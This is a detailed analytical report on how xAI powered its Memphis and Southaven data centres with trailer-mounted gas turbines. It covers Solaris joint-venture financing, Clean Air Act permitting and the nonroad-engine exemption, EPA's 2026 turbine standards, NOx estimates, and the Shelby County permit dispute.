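Solaris and xAI formed Stateline on 28 April 2025, three days before xAI reached full grid power for the first phase of Colossus 1. While xAI was preparing to remove turbines in Memphis, it was also arranging a much larger supply elsewhere. The contract covers up to about 900 megawatts for an initial term of seven years. Solaris owns 50.1% of the venture, which buys the equipment and rents it to MZX Tech, so xAI rents the equipment from a company it nearly half owns.

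Each lease begins once the equipment has been installed and tested. None had begun by 31 March 2026, although xAI had been running turbines at Southaven since August 2025. xAI almost certainly rented those first turbines under other agreements. The seven-year contract shows that by the spring of 2025 xAI was planning for years of gas power. It does not prove that xAI meant to keep any particular trailer for seven years, because some of the joint venture's equipment may be for the permanent plant that Mississippi approved in March 2026.

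The venture's financing also runs for years. Stateline can borrow up to $550 million or 80% of the equipment's cost, whichever is less. Once a portion of the loan converts to its long-term rate, Stateline repays it over six years, with a fifth due at the end. The lender has a claim only on Stateline's equipment and contracts, not on the rest of Solaris. If xAI stopped paying, the lender would depend largely on finding another customer for the turbines, which is easier because they can be moved.

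### Temporary stays and long-lived machines

In August 2024, Hardiman wrote that the Memphis turbines were not designed to be permanent, which proved partly right. The Greater Memphis Chamber announced in May 2025 that the turbines powering the first phase would be removed within two months, but xAI kept others at the site and received a permit for turbines there in July.

"Temporary" describes how long a turbine stays in one place. Both the turbine and the site's need for power can last far longer. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the periods that regulators use with those in contracts and accounts. The table combines the paper's figures with those in Solaris's filings.

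| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| A turbine's stay under Mississippi's mobile-source authorisation | Under 12 months |
| A turbine's stay in the federal temporary category | Up to 24 months |
| Life of a turbine's engine core, running non-stop | About 3.4 years |
| Repayment of the Stateline loan, after conversion | 6 years |
| Initial term of Solaris's contract with xAI | 7 years |
| xAI's rights to pipeline capacity for Southaven | Until 2035 |
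| Solaris's contract with another data centre | Up to 18 years |
| Period over which Solaris depreciates a turbine | 25 years |

Solaris spreads the cost of a turbine over 25 years of expected use, but that of the engine core, the part that wears out fastest, over only 30,000 hours of operation. A data centre that runs day and night would use up a core in under three and a half years, so a turbine may go through several cores in its lifetime. Its owner can also move it between customers during that time.

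Qiang and colleagues report that Solaris holds exclusive rights, subject to certain conditions, to manage the joint venture's equipment and send it elsewhere. In early 2026 Solaris agreed to rent one of its other customers more than 500 megawatts for an initial ten years from 2027, and it later enlarged that contract to a 660-megawatt plant for up to 18 years, according to The Energy Mag's *Solaris Energy Infrastructure Reports $219 Million Revenue for Q2 2026* (2026).

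Qiang and colleagues give an example from South Australia, where the state government installed nine TM2500 turbines as a temporary emergency power plant in 2017. By 2022, private operators had moved them to two other power stations, where they run under 25-year leases.

This affects who has a reason to pay for pollution controls. A customer that needs a turbine for a year gets little from SCR equipment that could last decades, while a company that expects to rent out the same turbine for 25 years can spread the cost over several customers. Solaris has bought 29.7% of an investment vehicle that holds a stake in a supplier of SCR systems, and has noted that some places require SCR in permits that last several years. The incentive to install SCR is much weaker where a regulator allows turbines on a site for short periods without it.

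### Why a developer pays more for this power

Small turbines on trailers are an expensive way to make electricity. Based on the manufacturer's figures in the August 2024 letter, an SMT-130 turns about 35% of the energy in its fuel into electricity, much less than a combined-cycle station does. The customer also pays to rent the turbines and needs spare capacity that the grid would otherwise provide.

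Developers accept this because the computers earn far more than the electricity costs. *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's analysis for Cleanview, reports that an AI data centre can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. A grid connection can take as long as seven years, according to an earlier edition. At Cleanview's rate, the 150 megawatts at Colossus 1 would bring in $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion a year, or $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion over the eight months between Musk's announcement and the full grid connection.

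The extra cost of the electricity is small by comparison. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* puts the premium for on-site gas at 2% to 6% of revenue, and argues that a developer can sensibly pay twice as much for power that arrives sooner. At annual revenue of $11 million per megawatt, the premium is $220,000 to $660,000 per megawatt each year, or roughly $25 to $75 per megawatt-hour if the site runs constantly.

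These estimates measure revenue rather than profit, and most of the revenue has to pay for chips. A delay may also postpone revenue rather than destroy it. The loss is real when the chips have already arrived and are losing value, or when customers go elsewhere in the meantime. Costa Samaras, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Gaffney that companies go as fast as they can because each day offline costs them potential revenue.

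The figure is only a rough guide for xAI in 2024. The company had built Colossus 1 to train Grok and was not renting it out, so the benefit of starting early was a better model sooner, which is hard to value in dollars. By 2026 xAI was earning revenue from renting out GPUs. Under the original contract, Anthropic pays $15 billion a year for about 325,000 GPUs, which probably need around 500 megawatts. That works out to about $30 million per megawatt a year, well above Cleanview's range.

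In a newer and higher estimate, SemiAnalysis calculates that selling the output of AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, or $100 million per megawatt. The company selling the models could earn that much, but the data centre's owner would receive only part of it. SemiAnalysis also estimates that a power plant for an off-grid data centre with a gigawatt of computing would cost about $5 billion. At Cleanview's rate, the data centre would take in that much in five or six months.

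Few companies had acted on this reasoning by mid-2026. Thomas counted about 90,000 megawatts of planned on-site power at American data centres, but only about 2,000 megawatts in operation, of which xAI had 1,498. The calculation applies to any delay, including waiting for an air permit. At Cleanview's rate, a 150-megawatt site would lose $125 million to $150 million in revenue for each month it waited.

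## What an air permit requires and which turbines escape it

A company that wants to build a large gas-fired power plant in the United States needs an air permit before construction starts. In July 2025 xAI told Mississippi's regulator that it was allowed to run turbines at Southaven without one. The regulator agreed because it considered a turbine on a trailer that stays for less than 12 months to be a mobile source, in the same legal class as a bulldozer. Whether that view is right depends on linked definitions in federal law.

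### Who sets the rules

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets national limits on the concentration of several common pollutants in outdoor air, including NO2, ozone, carbon monoxide and fine particles. Each state then writes a state implementation plan with the rules and permit programmes it will use to stay within those limits. Once the EPA approves a plan, federal courts can enforce it and private citizens can sue under it. To drop a permit requirement, a state must amend its plan and get the EPA's approval again.

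In Mississippi, staff at the Department of Environmental Quality review applications, and a separate Permit Board issues the permits. Tennessee lets some of its larger counties, including Shelby County, run their own programmes.

In areas that meet the national air quality limits, a large new source of pollution needs a Prevention of Significant Deterioration permit, under a programme that dates from 1977. The rules are stricter in areas that exceed the limits, where the company has to meet the lowest achievable emission rate and offset its pollution with cuts elsewhere. For a turbine, that rate could be below 5 parts per million (ppm) of NOx in the exhaust, achieved with SCR, according to the EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026).

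The EPA classes DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, as meeting the limits, so the less strict programme applies there. But the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ozone readings in the county have been above the national limit for several years. It also cites a clause in Mississippi's plan that requires offsets for a new major source wherever the air exceeds the limits, whatever the official classification.

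### From application to permit

A company that wants to build a power plant in an area like DeSoto County goes through roughly these steps:

1. It calculates the plant's potential to emit, meaning the pollution the plant would release in a year at full capacity.
2. It compares this figure with the major-source threshold. For a plant made up of simple-cycle turbines, the threshold is 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant (an American ton is 2,000 pounds).
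3. If the plant is above the threshold, the company applies for a major-source permit and waits for it before starting construction.
4. It proposes an emission limit for each major pollutant, based on the best available control technology.
5. It models how the exhaust will spread, to show that the plant will not cause or contribute to a breach of the national limits.
6. The regulator publishes information about the application and takes comments from the public.
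7. The regulator refuses the permit or issues it with binding limits.
8. After building the plant, the company certifies the construction, starts operating, and applies for a separate operating permit.

Under the Act, the regulator has up to a year to decide on a complete major-source application.

A plant's potential to emit is a legal figure that can be far higher than its actual emissions. The calculation assumes the plant runs all 8,760 hours of the year, and it counts pollution controls only if a regulator can enforce their use. A company can lower the figure by accepting a binding limit on the plant's operating hours or emissions. If the limit brings the plant below the threshold, regulators call it a synthetic minor source.

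A company can also make the figure look smaller by getting separate permits for parts of the plant. Data centre operators frequently split permits across individual generators or turbines, according to The Next Web's *The EPA wants to make data centre pollution disclosure optional*. Regulators are supposed to group equipment that belongs to the same industry, stands on the same or adjoining land and has the same owner or operator, so 27 turbines in one yard should count as one source.

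Mississippi's plan requires a construction permit for any new stationary source of the common pollutants, whether it emits more or less than 250 tons, unless one of fifteen exclusions applies. These include exclusions for mobile sources, recreational heaters and equipment for preparing food for sale. According to the NAACP, none covers equipment just because it is temporary.

Best available control technology is an emission limit, despite the name. The regulator sets it case by case, at the greatest reduction achievable after accounting for energy use, cost and environmental side effects. The usual method is to list every known control, remove those that would not work at the plant, rank the rest, and start with the most effective. The company can move down the list only if it shows that the better option costs too much or does other harm. The plant has to meet the limit continuously, and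 the limit cannot be weaker than the national standard for that type of equipment.

A company that builds without a required permit risks a civil penalty of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $3.7 million over 30 days. That is a small fraction of the revenue a 150-megawatt data centre could lose by waiting a month for its permit, so the penalty is a weak deterrent for such a company. A court order to switch off the turbines would cost far more, but only if it came while the company still needed them.

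### The calculation for 27 turbines

The NAACP's lawsuit covers the 27 turbines that xAI installed at Southaven between August and December 2025. The NAACP lists them as follows:

| Model | Number | Capacity of each | Total | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-130 | 14 | 13 MW | 182 MW | Yes |
| TM2500, older version | 4 | 22 MW | 88 MW | No |
| TM2500, newer versions | 8 | 25 MW | 200 MW | No |
| M35 | 1 | 25 MW | 25 MW | No |
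| All | 27 | | 495 MW | |

The plaintiffs put the potential to emit at about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, nearly seven times the threshold. A rough calculation shows that this is plausible. The EPA reports that most trailer-mounted turbines come with a manufacturer's guarantee of 25 ppm of NOx. If a turbine turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, it burns about 10.2 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour. At 25 ppm, each million Btu produces about 0.092 pounds of NOx:

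10.2 × 0.092 ≈ 0.94 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour

0.94 × 8,760 hours ÷ 2,000 ≈ 4.1 tons per megawatt per year

| What the calculation counts | NOx per year |
|---|---|
| Only the 13 turbines without SCR (313 MW) | About 1,280 tons |
| All 27, if SCR removes 90% from the SMT-130s | About 1,360 tons |
| All 27, ignoring SCR because no permit requires it | About 2,030 tons |

The NAACP's estimate is between the second and third figures. Even the lowest of the three is five times the threshold, so these turbines would be a major source under any reasonable assumptions unless xAI had accepted binding limits. At 4.1 tons per megawatt, a plant reaches 250 tons with about 61 megawatts, or three TM2500s.

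The plaintiffs also estimate emissions of 580 tons of carbon monoxide a year, above the same 250-ton threshold, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. A source of hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde becomes major at 10 tons a year of any one of them, or 25 tons in total. A major source of formaldehyde has to meet separate standards, usually by passing the exhaust over another catalyst, and has to test and monitor its emissions.

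The permit process can make a large difference to emissions. In March 2026, Mississippi permitted a different set of turbines on the same site to emit 423 tons of NOx a year from 1,200 megawatts, or 0.35 tons per megawatt. By the plaintiffs' figures, the 27 unpermitted turbines could emit 3.4 tons per megawatt, about ten times as much. That difference is consistent with their claim that the best available technology would cut NOx by 90% or more at the turbines without SCR.

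If the turbines are stationary sources, then, xAI almost certainly needed a major-source permit. The exemption depends on their being something else.

### When an engine counts as mobile

The Clean Air Act regulates mobile sources mainly through the manufacturer. The EPA sets emission standards for a type of engine, the manufacturer certifies that its engines meet them, and the person who uses the engine does not need an air permit. This system covers cars, lorries and nonroad engines, such as those in bulldozers and lawnmowers.

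Under section 1068.30 of the EPA's regulations, an internal combustion engine can qualify as a nonroad engine in three ways. It can power equipment that drives itself, such as a bulldozer, or equipment that moves while it works, such as a lawnmower. It can also qualify by being "portable or transportable", which means that it is designed to be moved from one location to another. Signs of this include wheels, skids, carrying handles, a trailer or a platform.

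An engine that passes one of these tests can still fall outside the definition. Two of the exclusions matter for turbines:

- The engine is subject to a federal New Source Performance Standard, one of the national emission standards that the EPA sets for types of stationary equipment.
- The engine is in the portable group and "remains or will remain" at one location for more than 12 consecutive months.

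The words "will remain" make a portable engine stationary from its first day if a company plans to keep it in one place for three years. Replacing the engine doesn't restart the count of months at that location. If a company runs one trailer for ten months and then another for the same job for ten more, the total is 20 months, and neither engine is a nonroad engine.

Moving an engine may not prevent it from counting as stationary. In an example from a neighbouring section of the code, reproduced by J. J. Keller, a transportable engine spends 18 months at one site and then moves to a second, where it will stay for at least 12 months, and it counts as stationary at both.

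### Arguments over the trailers

The case for the exemption starts with the plain meaning of the regulations, which count a gas turbine as an "engine" and list a trailer as one sign that an engine is transportable. The EPA accepts that turbines are a kind of internal combustion engine and could "in theory" count as nonroad engines. Mississippi's plan exempts mobile sources. In its letter of 29 July 2025, the state's regulator applied that exemption on condition that each turbine remains on a portable unit, such as a flatbed trailer, and stays for less than 12 months.

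Supporters can also point to the rules for piston engines. A company may run a portable piston generator at a site for up to 12 months as a nonroad engine. Turbines tend to emit less pollution than piston engines for the same amount of power. In its 2024 proposal, the EPA called the lack of a similar provision for turbines anomalous and noted that getting a permit could take longer than the need for temporary power would last.

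The main objection is based on the exclusion for engines subject to a federal standard. The EPA has had such standards for stationary gas turbines since 1979. They now cover any turbine that can burn more than 10 million Btu of fuel an hour, enough to generate about one megawatt. Every turbine at Southaven is well above that size. On this reading, large turbines were never nonroad engines, so the 12-month limit is irrelevant.

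The 2006 standards apply only to stationary turbines, but a turbine on a trailer can count as stationary. Under their definition, a stationary turbine is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function", and it may "be mounted on a vehicle for portability". The Southaven turbines meet this definition because they do not drive themselves and they generate electricity standing still. The standards therefore apply to them, and the exclusion takes them out of the nonroad category.

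The Act itself contains this exclusion, so the EPA could not simply delete it from its regulations. But it could change the standards so that they no longer cover some turbines.

The comparison with piston engines also supports the NAACP's case. The stationary standards don't cover portable piston engines because the EPA has separate nonroad standards for them. It has none for portable turbines, so if large turbines counted as nonroad engines today, they might have to meet, in the EPA's words, "no emission standards at all". Some of the small generators at Colossus 1 in 2024 may have been piston engines. If so, xAI had a much better argument for those machines than for its turbines.

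The plaintiffs also argue from physical evidence that xAI meant to generate power at the site for a long time. According to the NAACP, xAI laid concrete pads under the turbines and installed at least ten transformers, along with gas, water and electrical lines. The stacks on the SMT-130s are about as tall as a three-storey building. The seven-year Stateline contract also suggests a long stay. A company could use the same pads for a series of trailers, but under the replacement rule, their time there would be added together.

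There is also a dispute about who may grant an exemption. Mississippi's regulator was interpreting its own state's plan, and courts often give some weight to such readings. The NAACP replies that the plan is also federal law, and that a state agency cannot excuse a company from it by letter. The plaintiffs say the 12-month condition does not appear in the plan's list of exclusions. It closely resembles the one in the federal nonroad definition. If the regulator took it from there, it used one part of the definition but not the exclusion for equipment that already has a federal standard.

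The NAACP has the stronger argument under the text in force in 2025 and 2026, and the EPA set out the same reading in January 2026. The federal court allowed the claim to proceed in October 2026.

### The January 2026 standards

The EPA published new turbine standards on 15 January 2026. The Clean Air Act requires it to review such standards at least every eight years, but the previous set dated from 2006. The Environmental Defense Fund and others sued over the delay in 2022, and the EPA agreed to a court-supervised deadline. The new standards apply to turbines whose construction, modification or reconstruction began after 13 December 2024.

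These standards are a national minimum, and a permit can be stricter. The limits are in ppm of NOx in dry exhaust, adjusted to 15% oxygen so that an operator cannot meet them by diluting the exhaust with air. The EPA sorts turbines by the heat input from their fuel, so the sizes in this table are approximate conversions to electrical output, assuming an efficiency of one third.

| New gas-fired turbine | Approximate size | Share of full-capacity use over 12 months | NOx limit |
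|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 5 MW | Any | 25 ppm |
| Medium | 5 to 83 MW | Up to 45% | 25 ppm |
| Medium | 5 to 83 MW | Over 45% | 15 ppm |
| Large | Over 83 MW | Up to 45% | 9 or 25 ppm, depending on efficiency |
| Large | Over 83 MW | Over 45% | 5 ppm |
| Temporary | Up to 83 MW | Any | 25 ppm |

Only the 5 ppm limit is based on SCR. In December 2024, under the Biden administration, the EPA had proposed limits based on SCR for turbines of every size if they ran often enough. After reading the comments, it concluded that SCR costs too much for the NOx it removes, except on large, heavily used turbines.

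Outside observers disagreed about whether the rule was strict or lenient. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* compares it with the 2024 proposal. The law firm Taft's *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines* describes it as a tightening, which is also largely right compared with the 2006 limits, since the limit for a heavily used medium turbine fell from 25 to 15 ppm.

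Each turbine at Southaven is medium-sized. The national standards would not require SCR on new turbines of that size, even if they were permanent equipment. Only a permit, with limits based on the best available control technology, could have required xAI to install SCR on every turbine.

### Temporary turbines

The temporary category is new. An owner may run a small or medium turbine at one location for up to 24 months at the 25 ppm limit. The owner must keep on site a manufacturer's certificate that the turbine meets the limit, and needs a performance test only once every five years. The turbine does not have to be on a trailer.

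The EPA first proposed 12 months, but commenters asked for 18 months or two years, and it chose two years. It added conditions to stop owners from using the category for permanent power plants. If a turbine stays longer than 24 months, it loses its temporary status for the whole period, so the owner may have been in violation from the start. Replacing it with another temporary turbine or moving it within the same facility does not extend the time.

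The temporary category could still let a data centre's turbines emit more. A medium turbine that runs day and night would have to meet a limit of 15 ppm as permanent equipment, but 25 ppm as temporary equipment. The EPA justified the higher limit partly by expecting temporary turbines to average less than 45% of capacity, because they spend time in storage or on the road. A turbine at an AI data centre, however, could run almost without a break for two years.

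The temporary category is not an exemption from permits. The EPA stated that turbines on vehicles remain subject to the stationary standards, as they were under the earlier versions, and that a group of temporary turbines can be a major source. It offered narrower kinds of relief:

- In a major-source application, a regulator can leave temporary emissions out of the analysis of whether the plant would breach the national air limits. The EPA has treated emissions lasting up to two years as temporary for this purpose since 1978.
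- A turbine that is not a major source, or at one, needs no federal operating permit.
- States may write a single general permit for small sites with temporary turbines, so that each site doesn't need its own.
- The 25 ppm limit is legally enforceable, so a company can use it to calculate its potential to emit.

None of this would have made the Southaven plant a minor source, because the rough calculation above already assumes 25 ppm and the result is still far over the threshold.

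### What the news reports got right and wrong

Some news reports in January 2026 presented the rule as an EPA ruling that xAI had used its turbines illegally. They were right that the EPA had rejected the exemption's main premise. The agency said it had historically regulated turbines as stationary sources, "even those that may be portable".

But the EPA was writing a general rule, not deciding a case against xAI. It did not find a violation or impose a penalty, and it said the rule was not meant to apply to past conduct. Reports that the EPA had closed a loophole were also misleading because, according to the EPA, there had never been one for large turbines. The rule supports the NAACP's argument, but only a court or an enforcement action can decide whether xAI broke the law.

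The law firm Clark Hill's article *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) overstates how much the rule reduces permit obligations for certain data centre turbines. It gives two ways to qualify. One is a new mobile category that, as the firm acknowledges, the EPA had yet to create. The other is for turbines with a permit as temporary equipment, so the company still has to get one.

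### The plan for a nonroad category

The EPA's January rule includes a conditional exclusion for portable turbines that has no effect yet. If the EPA adopts emission standards for these turbines as nonroad engines, a turbine that fits the nonroad definition and is certified under those standards will no longer count as stationary. Its exhaust would then need no air permit, and the manufacturer would have to show that the turbine meets the standards. Some commenters worried about air quality where a company gathers many such turbines in one place, and the EPA decided that the question needed more study.

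On 31 March 2026 the EPA's head of air policy, Aaron Szabo, confirmed to state regulators that the agency was considering treating large on-site generators at data centres as mobile sources, according to *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (Collins and Boudreau, 2026). In September John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said that senior people at the EPA had described a "hasty" proposal driven by concern for data centres, Axios reported in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (2026).

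The EPA's proposal reportedly went to the White House for review in October 2026, which is normally the last step before publication. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Coming Soon* describes it as a plan to weaken pollution limits for the turbines that power data centres. The agency had apparently not published it by early December and would still have to take public comments and issue a final rule, so a change is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

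The change would help a company like xAI less if the EPA keeps the current nonroad definition, because the 12-month limit and the replacement rule would still apply, and a plant that runs for years on portable turbines would still need a permit. Existing turbines might not qualify, since their manufacturers built them before there was a nonroad standard to certify them against. The proposal may also weaken xAI's defence. If portable turbines were already mobile sources in 2025, the EPA would have less need for a new rule to make them so, although agencies do sometimes write rules to clarify existing law.

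On 11 May 2026 the EPA issued a separate proposal to let companies build the parts of a plant that emit nothing before the permit arrives, according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026). This could shorten the wait for a permit but not remove it. Companies would bear the financial risk of building early, because the regulator could still refuse the permit or add unexpected conditions, according to E&E News' *EPA plan would let work start on data centers, power plants*.

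At a site like Southaven, a company could probably lay pads, put up buildings and install transformers during the review, then bring in the turbines once it had the permit. The public could still comment, but by then the company might have spent heavily on the site, which could make it harder for a regulator to refuse the permit.

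## The Memphis regulator and the turbines at Colossus 1

The Shelby County Health Department knew by August 2024 that xAI was running gas turbines in Memphis without an air permit. It neither approved the turbines nor ordered xAI to remove them, because it considered turbines that stayed for less than a year outside its authority. It first put its legal reasons in writing on 2 July 2025, the day it gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, by which time xAI had installed as many as 35.

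### June to August 2024

City council members learned of the project from the press, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned compilation of permit and court documents. The June 2024 announcement also surprised people living near the site. State Representative Justin Pearson complained that elected officials and economic development leaders had signed nondisclosure agreements and made decisions without residents' input. Bobby White of the Greater Memphis Chamber, the business group that announced the project, defended the secrecy. "Confidentiality is a hallmark of economic development," he said in Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk’s Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits*.

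A satellite image from 12 June, a week after the announcement, shows 16 turbines on the site. In July the Southern Environmental Law Center asked the county for its records on xAI. A county attorney replied on 1 August that the health department had no permit applications for the address and no notes of any meeting about the project.

On 10 August Hardiman reported that the department did not require permits for the temporary turbines. A source close to xAI said the company could run them "by right for 364 days", but did not say who had granted that right. Fortune (2025) reported that officials later described the same 364-day exemption. The number may come from the 12-month limit in the federal definition of a nonroad engine, though *xAI Colossus Memphis* traces it to regional EPA guidance on operating permits. If so, the guidance would not have settled whether xAI needed a construction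 permit.

### The letter of 26 August 2024

On 26 August, the law center wrote to the department on behalf of Memphis Community Against Pollution and three other groups. It asked the department to check whether xAI had permits and, if not, to order the turbines off until xAI obtained them. It made the same legal argument, based on the federal standard for large turbines, that the NAACP later used at Southaven. It also sent copies to the EPA and Tennessee's environment department, so county, state and federal regulators had the argument in writing a week before Musk announced that 100,000 GPUs were online.

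Under the county's air code, the health officer must issue a notice once there is evidence of a violation, and can order a shutdown if the company does not correct it. In December 2021 the department ordered another company, Planter's Gin Company, to stop operating immediately because it had no permit. But these powers depend on a violation, so when the department decided that xAI's turbines needed no permit, it also decided that it had no duty to intervene.

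The groups estimated that the turbines could emit about 130 tons of NOx a year, which would make them the county's ninth-largest source. That is about half the 250-ton threshold for a major source, so the 2024 complaint was about an ordinary construction permit, which the county also requires for smaller sources.

The letter's estimate was probably too low. It assumed that the 14 small generators produced 2.5 megawatts each, but when the groups appealed against xAI's permit a year later, they identified the generators as 5.2-megawatt Caterpillar turbines. With the four larger machines, that makes about 137 megawatts for xAI's first 100,000 GPUs, instead of 99. The identification also weakens the possible defence that the small generators were piston engines. Each burned about six times as much fuel as the minimum at which the federal turbine standard applies.

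### The application and the April 2025 images

In January 2025 xAI applied, through an affiliate called CTC Property, for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. It already had far more than that on the site. These counts come from the environmental groups, who based them mainly on satellite and aerial images:

| Date | Turbines on site |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2024 | 16 |
| 26 August 2024 | At least 21, three of them apparently not yet running |
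| 24 November 2024 | 27 |
| 26 February 2025 | 34 |
| April 2025 | 35 |
| 1 July 2025 | 24 to 26 |

The public learned of the 35 turbines on 9 April 2025 from aerial photographs in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025). Their combined capacity was about 421 megawatts. According to Wittenberg's *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (2025), none of the turbines had equipment to limit smog-forming pollution.

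Days later the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that xAI was running only 15 of the turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center then arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which detects the heat of a working turbine. The images, which the center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* dates to 24 April, showed more than 30 in operation.

The images are strong evidence against the mayor's figure for that day, but they can't show how many turbines xAI ran on average. Fuel or generation records could, but the department had no reason to collect them because it had decided that it did not regulate the turbines. The mayor's figure of 15 may have come from the permit application, which gave the same number. White was still using that figure when Inside Climate News reported on the permit in July.

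Hundreds of people came to the department's public meeting on 25 April. *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit* (Hardiman, 2025) reports that the department received more than 1,000 written comments. Inside Climate News puts the number above 2,000 and says most opposed the turbines.

On 29 May the NAACP called for an emergency shutdown. Its *xAI Data Center* (2025), a letter to the department and the city's utility, criticised their "lackadaisical approach". The utility answered that it had no authority over turbine permits and had to serve any customer in its territory. On 17 June the NAACP gave xAI formal notice that it intended to sue.

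The EPA said it was working with the health department to review the concerns. Wittenberg reports that xAI officials met EPA head Lee Zeldin about a month before the county issued the permit, but there is no evidence that the meeting influenced the county's decision.

### The permit of 2 July 2025

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Turbines | 15 SMT-130s, with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts |
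| Pollution control | SCR on the turbines |
| NOx in the exhaust | 2 ppm |
| Carbon monoxide | 2.5 ppm |
| Volatile organic compounds, including formaldehyde | 2 ppm |
| Potential to emit | 87.14 tons of NOx a year |
| Records | NOx over the previous 12 months, recorded monthly |
| Expiry | 2 January 2027 |

The Greater Memphis Chamber gives the concentrations, and *xAI Colossus Memphis* gives the annual total and record-keeping terms. The total is 0.35 tons of NOx per megawatt, the same rate that Mississippi later set for the permitted turbines at Southaven. The permit therefore required a similarly large cut in pollution from the turbines it covered.

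The Chamber described the 15 turbines as a secondary backup, for use after the site's batteries, but the permit allows much more use than that. At 2 ppm, 247 megawatts of turbines running every hour of the year would emit roughly 80 tons of NOx, close to the permit's figure. xAI seems to have used the turbines for more than emergencies, since both the turbines and the TVA were supplying Colossus 1 by the end of the summer, according to Earthjustice.

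The permit's main weakness is monitoring. According to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, the permit does not require continuous measurement of NOx or set limits over periods of a few hours, although the department's draft permit for a nearby TVA gas plant did both. A fault in the SCR could therefore go unnoticed for some time. If all 15 turbines ran without SCR at 25 ppm, they would emit 87 tons in about a month. The department's lawyer, David Ayliffe, nevertheless described the monitoring requirements as stringent.

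### The year before the permit

The department did not fine xAI for the earlier turbines. In its replies to public comments, it said those turbines were not pertinent to the application for the permanent ones, the Memphis Flyer reported. It gave its legal reasons the same day in a separate letter to the law center. The technical manager, Wasim Khokhar, said "no exemption is needed" because the permit rules for stationary sources don't apply to nonroad engines. The department classified temporary turbines of any size as nonroad engines.

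This reasoning also determined which permit xAI needed. If the temporary turbines did not count, the site had no existing source of pollution, so 15 turbines emitting 87 tons a year were a new minor source. Counting the temporary turbines meant that xAI was adding turbines to an existing major source. The groups calculated that at least 11 turbines outside the permit were still there on 2 July and could emit 560 tons a year. Adding as little as 40 tons of NOx to a major source can trigger the stricter review, although a company can sometimes subtract the emissions of equipment it is removing.

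The department also left open whether xAI had kept to the 364 days. That period had ended by 11 June 2025 for any turbine on the site on 12 June 2024. At least 24 turbines were still there on 1 July, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The groups' count for that day includes four of the small Caterpillar model that xAI had installed by 12 June 2024. If they were the same machines, they had stayed past even the 364-day limit that officials had described. Satellite images can't show whether xAI had replaced them.

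The decision also didn't stop xAI from bringing in more temporary turbines. *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines* (Wittenberg, 2025) reported that Brent Mayo, xAI's senior manager for infrastructure, told the Rotary Club of Memphis on 15 July that the company was "copying and pasting" its approach to power at its second data centre. The first turbines arrived in Southaven about two weeks later.

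### Jobs, taxes and neighbours

On its website, the Chamber promised about 500 well-paid jobs. Inside Climate News found xAI advertising 139 positions in the summer of 2025, 21 of them in Memphis, but could not establish how many people already worked there.

The tax benefits are easier to identify. Gaffney reports that companies coming to Memphis often negotiate property-tax cuts of up to 75%, but that Young says xAI did not ask for one. The city later reserved 25% of the property tax from xAI's facilities, up to $100 million, for projects within five miles of two xAI sites. Only 1% is set aside for environmental work.

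xAI also promised an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater, which the Chamber said would save 4.745 billion gallons of water from the local aquifer each year, or 13 million gallons a day. Construction stopped partway through. Sarah Houston, who runs the advocacy group Protect Our Aquifer, told the city council that finishing it would cost another $100 million. The city had no binding agreement, and its attorney acknowledged that it was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership". SpaceX has told officials that work could restart in early 2027.

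xAI said the 15 permitted turbines, which have SCR, would make the site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country". At 2 ppm of NOx, they are clean for small gas turbines. But xAI's claim doesn't cover the 35 turbines without SCR, which caused most of the anger in Memphis.

For residents, the turbines added to a long history of industrial pollution. Boxtown, a nearby neighbourhood founded by freed slaves in 1863, is now close to a refinery and a steelworks. In 2023 people in the area celebrated the closure of a sterilisation plant that released ethylene oxide, which causes cancer, and a year later they learned about xAI. "We’ve dealt with enough," Dorthy Seawood, a resident, told Inside Climate News.

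The department replied that it had no legal basis to refuse an otherwise lawful permit on the grounds of the combined burden on a community. That may well be correct, because permit decisions mostly depend on a source's own emissions and its effect on compliance with the national air limits. But it doesn't explain why the department didn't act against the temporary turbines, since the groups had complained that xAI had no permit for those at all.

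### The appeal

On 16 July 2025 the law center appealed the permit to the Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board, whose members are appointed by the city and county mayors. It represented the NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green, a local environmental group. The groups asked the board to cancel the permit and to rule that large turbines cannot be classed as nonroad engines, according to the NAACP (2025).

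Critics argued that xAI's permit application proved that the same turbines had needed a permit from the start. This argument is weak because a permanent turbine needs a permit under either side's reading of the law. Their claim that the site was already a major source of air pollution was much stronger.

xAI called the appeal "baseless" and politically driven. It told WREG that it had already decommissioned all the temporary turbines and was running only those the permit allowed.

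The board heard the case on 15 December, five months after the filing, in a session of about seven hours. Each side could put forward six public speakers. The Memphis Flyer reported that no member of the public had filled in a card to speak for xAI, so the chairman called people the company had named, including its health and safety manager. "I have been dumped on a lot by the city," said Batsell Booker, a Boxtown resident whom Wurm quotes.

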